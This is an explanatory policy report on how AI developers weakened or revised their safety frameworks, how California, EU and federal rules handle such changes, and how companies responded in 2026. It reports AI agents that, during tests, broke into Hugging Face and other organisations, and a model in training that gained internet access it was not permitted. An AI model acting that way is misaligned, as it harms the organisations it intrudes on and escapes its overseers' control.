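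Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those, companies added or strengthened about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking, though a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. The 75 percent figure is more relevant to durability, because a new promise doesn't make up for an old one that critics were relying on.

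On the strict count, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore seem to mention the areas where they weakened commitments about as often as those where they strengthened them, but to describe the weakenings less clearly. Zhu compares this to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but does not claim that companies meant to hide anything.

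Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and all the independent checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. The models mostly agreed with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but agreed much less often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53 percent to 30 when Zhu went back over the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64. The strict rate drops to 49 percent, however, if one counts sections of a document instead of single commitments. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it isn't clear whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

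A redline, a copy with every change marked, would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

That revision removed Anthropic's best-known promise. In its first framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Anthropic had already weakened this promise in October 2024, when it replaced the general commitment with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. At that point, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

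The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise as well. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

This time the company explained itself at length. It wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separately listed what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

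The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had read a draft of the rewrite and told Time magazine he worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Two months before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk relative to competitors. If every leading developer promises to stop only when it is clearly ahead, none of them has to stop in a close race.

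Anthropic's argument has some force. When OpenAI's board tried to enforce its mission in 2023, most of the staff were ready to continue the same work at Microsoft. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Since then, what Anthropic would lose by pausing (k in the earlier model) had grown, and no outsider could impose a penalty to match it.

The revision also changed more than the pause. It made 86 material changes, including additions. Sixty of them affected existing commitments, and 56 of those weakened, removed or moved a commitment. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes, and it gave no hint of 27 of them. One of those 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

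There was little visible pressure to restore the promise in the following months. Three days after the new version took effect, the Trump administration cut Anthropic off for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Users moved to Claude in large numbers in support of that refusal, the same week Anthropic gave up its earlier promise. The company has since revised the policy four times, publishing a redline of the changes each time. It also paused some training later in 2026, after the incidents described in the next section, though its policy no longer included the promise to do so.

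### What the laws require when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These large developers must publish a safety framework. If they make a "material modification" to it, a term the law does not define, they have thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

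*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The weakened bill follows an approach described in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026). Under this approach, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices, and public bodies have the power to check their claims.

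In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law adds audits, which could show whether a company follows its framework. But Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only a framework's current text will treat every unannounced change as the new baseline.

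California and the EU let companies decide most of what their safety frameworks say. A developer can raise a threshold or delete a promise to pause, as long as it gives a reason, which can be very general, and publishes the result (in California) or reports it to the AI Office (in the EU). Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on revisions closely follows SB 53. On 2 March 2026 it revised the risk levels in that document to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It later withdrew the earlier versions from the website hosting the document, so readers can't check what changed.

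SB 53 may give companies a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for ignoring a published commitment, but it can delete the commitment by publishing a new version of its framework with a paragraph of explanation. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend deleting anything the company might not be able to keep. The fine alone is too small to create much of this pressure, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it more.

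Microsoft is the one clear example of a company lowering its standard towards the legal minimum. It used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework should improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the EU code, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations".

### Who has enforced the rules

Much of the checking has come from outside government. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that borrowed its methods from the egg campaigns, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a tracker that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Such a tracker makes unannounced edits riskier, and laws that require publication make tracking easier. The nonprofit still can't punish a company except through publicity or a complaint to officials.

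According to Fortune, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law. Because companies write their own frameworks and can then explain what the wording meant, they have a good chance of avoiding a fine.

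xAI's revision looks like a simpler case. On 30 June 2026 xAI published a new framework with 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The old version set a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a standard test, while the new one promises to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" without giving a number. Zhu found no justification for the revision. If xAI counts as a large developer and published no justification elsewhere, it seems to have missed SB 53's thirty-day deadline. Attorney General Bonta has announced an investigation into xAI's Grok model, but it concerns sexual images made without consent, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

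California's largest enforcement action, its November lawsuit against OpenAI, doesn't appear to rely on SB 53 either. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. One likely reason is that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by very large harms, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that not covering the attack was a mistake.

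The gap left the state relying on subpoenas to ask about incidents. Two days after filing the suit, California published recommendations for broader legislation. They include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Attempts to override the state laws

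The technology industry wants one national standard, partly because companies find it costly to follow different rules in each state. In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then turned to executive power. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

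An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure has still had some effect:

- In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a bill requiring public safety plans from AI developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition, and it then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later won a seat there by beating a sitting senator in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
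- Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. That law did not deal with safety frameworks, but its fate shows that a state can retreat without losing in court.

In June two House members, one from each party, proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

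The Democratic victory in November changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia was still arguing against the three-year override at a panel on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". SB 53 had survived its first year, but its future depended on who controlled Congress.

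### Whether the laws have slowed the weakening

Zhu compared revisions published before SB 53 took effect with later ones. On the strict count, the share of changes that were silent rose from 60 percent to 67 percent. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell from 78 percent to 72 percent.

That small fall is misleading because the set of companies revising their frameworks changed between the two periods. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the law took effect, and OpenAI appears only before. Zhu's figures can be compared directly for the three companies with traced revisions in both periods.

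| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82 percent) | 56 of 60 (93 percent) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74 percent) | 6 of 16 (38 percent) |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59 percent) | 24 of 34 (71 percent) |
| All three | 83 of 112 (74 percent) | 86 of 110 (78 percent) |

Only Google DeepMind's share fell, and its later revision was minor. These figures give no sign that the law slowed the weakening, but they can't rule it out, because competition was also growing and companies might have cut more without the law. With only three companies, a single large revision such as Anthropic's can decide the result.

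The law also did not make companies noticeably more open about what they changed. Zhu and the Midas Project found evidence of unannounced revisions by comparing the versions themselves. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The AI Office already receives each signatory's updates, so it could make the same comparison now.

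The laws initially affected what companies wrote. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. xAI revised its framework on 30 December, strengthening three commitments, adding five and weakening one. Six months later it weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments.

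## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

California's law on safety frameworks was less than seven months old when OpenAI announced, on 21 July 2026, that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar breaches that other developers then reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a case in August. On 18 September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. In the cases where KTVU explains how a breach came to light, the source was the victim, the company's own review or a newspaper, rather than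 a regulator.

More than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety.

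### What the companies did

| Step | What it rests on | Who could object if the company dropped it | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Its own decision | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Over since 1 October; training now runs without internet access |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety rules | The same committee | Still withheld on 18 November |
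| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Terms that Anthropic set and published | The evaluators, in public | In place |
| White House accord | Six executives' signatures | Anyone, but with no legal remedy | No legal force; Anthropic was still citing it on 30 November |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Its own announcement | No outsider with power over the schedule | Due to run until January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A trial that it can end | No outsider with power to enforce it | Announced, with no public record of its use |

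OpenAI slowed down first. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The framework therefore seems to have had some effect, though by then SB 53 had made it more than a voluntary promise.

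The second pause began around 20 September, after a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). During its security review, the company used its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. They found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more, and OpenAI told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

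The rule that followed the pause is better evidence of durability than the pause itself, which was a single act. OpenAI promised to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it had adequate safeguards, and it repeated the policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). However, its wording changed from "no internet access" in October to "no live internet access" in November. The word "live" may only make the policy more precise, or it may allow the use of stored copies of websites.

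OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised concerns. This step has the strongest backing of the six, because the 2025 agreement with California lets the foundation's committee stop a release. But the November post says only that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. If OpenAI declared the model ready and the committee agreed, a state lawyer would need another ground to object.

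### Evaluators with desks in the building

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access much like an employee's. Six of them received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work itself.

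METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it may say so publicly without revealing what was cut, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

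METR's first findings suggest that the arrangement can produce unwelcome news. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the original commitment, which OpenAI had also made, excellent, but judged that neither company had delivered the full access it promised. He thinks the main obstacle is their wish to protect intellectual property.

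Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR could then tell the public, which would make it difficult for Anthropic to end the arrangement quietly, but METR could not impose fines or force Anthropic to restore its access.

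### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

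The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

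The accord names no testing method and no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could comply by hiring a lenient evaluator. The board committees may also achieve no more than those McDonnell, King and Soule studied.

A public pledge can still create some legal risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a lawsuit like California's for misleading the public, but a company that openly withdrew from the accord would be harder to sue.

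### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced further steps and called them a start that "we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. It would use the time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Small research projects would continue. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

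The second step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

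WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it. The delay did not stop sales, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It was holding back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

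Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. METR's staff might be able to check both, but Amodei did not say that anyone would. Tech Trenches still treats the delay as real because Anthropic had told investors about it in its prospectus, where a false statement would expose the company to lawsuits.

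That legal risk discourages Anthropic from inventing a delay but doesn't hold it to a real one, since shareholders would have little reason to complain if it started training early. The company had also removed its promise to pause from its safety policy in February, so the policy doesn't require it to wait until January or to wait again. As of early December, Anthropic had not yet reached the date when it would have to decide whether to continue the delay.

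### Why they slowed down

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October said that the company had "recently" put off training a new model for more than a month. In November the delay looked like a response to the elections or the stock market, but the decision came before both the vote on 3 November and the first day of trading in the company's shares on 19 November. Neither the election result nor pressure from new shareholders can therefore explain the decision, though they may explain why Amodei publicised it when he did.

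Internal alarm fits OpenAI's September pause best. The company stopped soon after discovering the problem and resumed once it had repaired the weaknesses it found. Continuing would have risked another break-in, which would have partly harmed OpenAI itself. In terms of the earlier model, k was low or even negative for a few weeks, so the company needed no enforcer to make it stop. By the same reasoning, such pauses should be short. Amodei's alarm also predates the incidents. He had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI.

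The effect of public pressure is harder to isolate because the pressure rose throughout the period. A coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than a hundred people protested against the company in San Francisco. Amodei said the delay did not follow any security incident or concern. If that is right, the general climate after the summer's breaches, including criticism from the industry's staff, is a more likely influence than a particular event.

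OpenAI had legal reasons for caution from July, because its agents had entered another company's systems without permission. But California didn't serve its subpoena until 29 September, after the second pause had begun and a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. California sued on 16 November, two days before OpenAI published its long account of how it manages risk. The suit may have affected what OpenAI chose to explain, but it came too late to have caused the pauses.

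Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that shareholders like safety, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A delay will test shareholders' patience more if a rival releases a better model during it.

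Competition can strengthen or weaken companies' safety commitments. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this account. On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI also published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. The statement included no threshold, deadline or enforcement body. Competition could just as easily end the slowdown, since each company knows that a rival's next model may be only weeks away.

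### Two quicker concessions

In June Anthropic withdrew a policy that had discreetly limited what researchers could do with its new model, Claude Fable 5, if they were using it to develop competing AI. Dent (2026) reported the reversal in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* on 11 June, the week the model came out. Anthropic had more reason to avoid annoying these researchers than most customers, because they write about its models. However, the reversal will be difficult to monitor, because Anthropic could reintroduce the restriction just as discreetly, and researchers would have to distinguish it from a model that was simply bad at the task.

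OpenAI conceded just as quickly on data centres. On 5 November, two days after several communities voted to ban, pause or restrict new ones, it promised to limit its use of secrecy agreements with public officials and to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure that its future sites need. It also promised water plans for each community and more openness about noise and construction, according to *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026). The electricity promise covers data centres that OpenAI "owns and operates", which appears to exclude those it rents from other companies.

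Voters had more power here than the researchers did in June. A town that has restricted data centres can make OpenAI's promises a condition of building one and write them into a permit or contract. Where no local authority does so, the pledges remain ordinary company policy. OpenAI also proposed rules requiring all developers to cover their electricity costs, which would stop competitors from undercutting it.

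### A mass movement or an inside game

Advocates of AI safety had argued about such methods before the incidents. Most had worked through officials, research institutes and jobs at AI companies, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". This approach led to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the EU's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute. But the insiders had not built enough public support to defend the rules they obtained. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

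Groups such as PauseAI want to supply that support. Its British director, Joseph Miller, points to the campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular agitation with work in Parliament. The comparison is only partly encouraging for people who expect dangerous AI soon. The abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the trade 20 years later, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

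Anton Leicht, a policy writer, opposes building a movement. He expects simplistic slogans to dominate it and muddle the policy debate, and he fears that association with people who look like cranks will hurt reasonable organisations. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist who reportedly belonged to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, replies that a radical wing can also help moderates. The lab found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then won policy changes.

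There is also disagreement about what would mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper attributes this partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death and partly to the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Responses to test messages don't show that people would vote or protest, but the 2026 elections fit the finding. Data centres, which affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods, became a major issue that quickly led to a concession.

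That success doesn't settle the argument in the movement's favour. A safety advocate quoted in Transformer had said he thought popular opponents of AI were misinformed about data centres' water use. A coalition that wins cheaper electricity and careful water plans may have no view on how long a company should wait before using a new model in research, and Leicht worries that its demands would crowd out that question. Supporters of a broad movement can answer that legislators who owe their seats to angry voters will at least listen to an expert who brings them a bill.

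### Probes and bills in Washington

Federal investigators have acted, though less visibly than California. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Neither inquiry is known to have led to a penalty. The commission can take companies to court, while a senator can mainly demand documents and hold hearings.

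Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block dangerous ones. Companies would have to admit evaluators, observe the 60-to-90-day wait, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Such a law would let outsiders enforce most of what Anthropic now does by choice. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

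Anthropic had asked for less in private. In October Politico reported that the company was promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics objected, and within days an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part on state law. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Public criticism evidently changed the company's stated position, but its lobbyists can change their requests again before Congress votes.

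Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more and have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In early December the ban was still a proposal, and Amodei's speed limit had no bill text or sponsor. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republican majority. Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take over both chambers in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start training. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill they pass.
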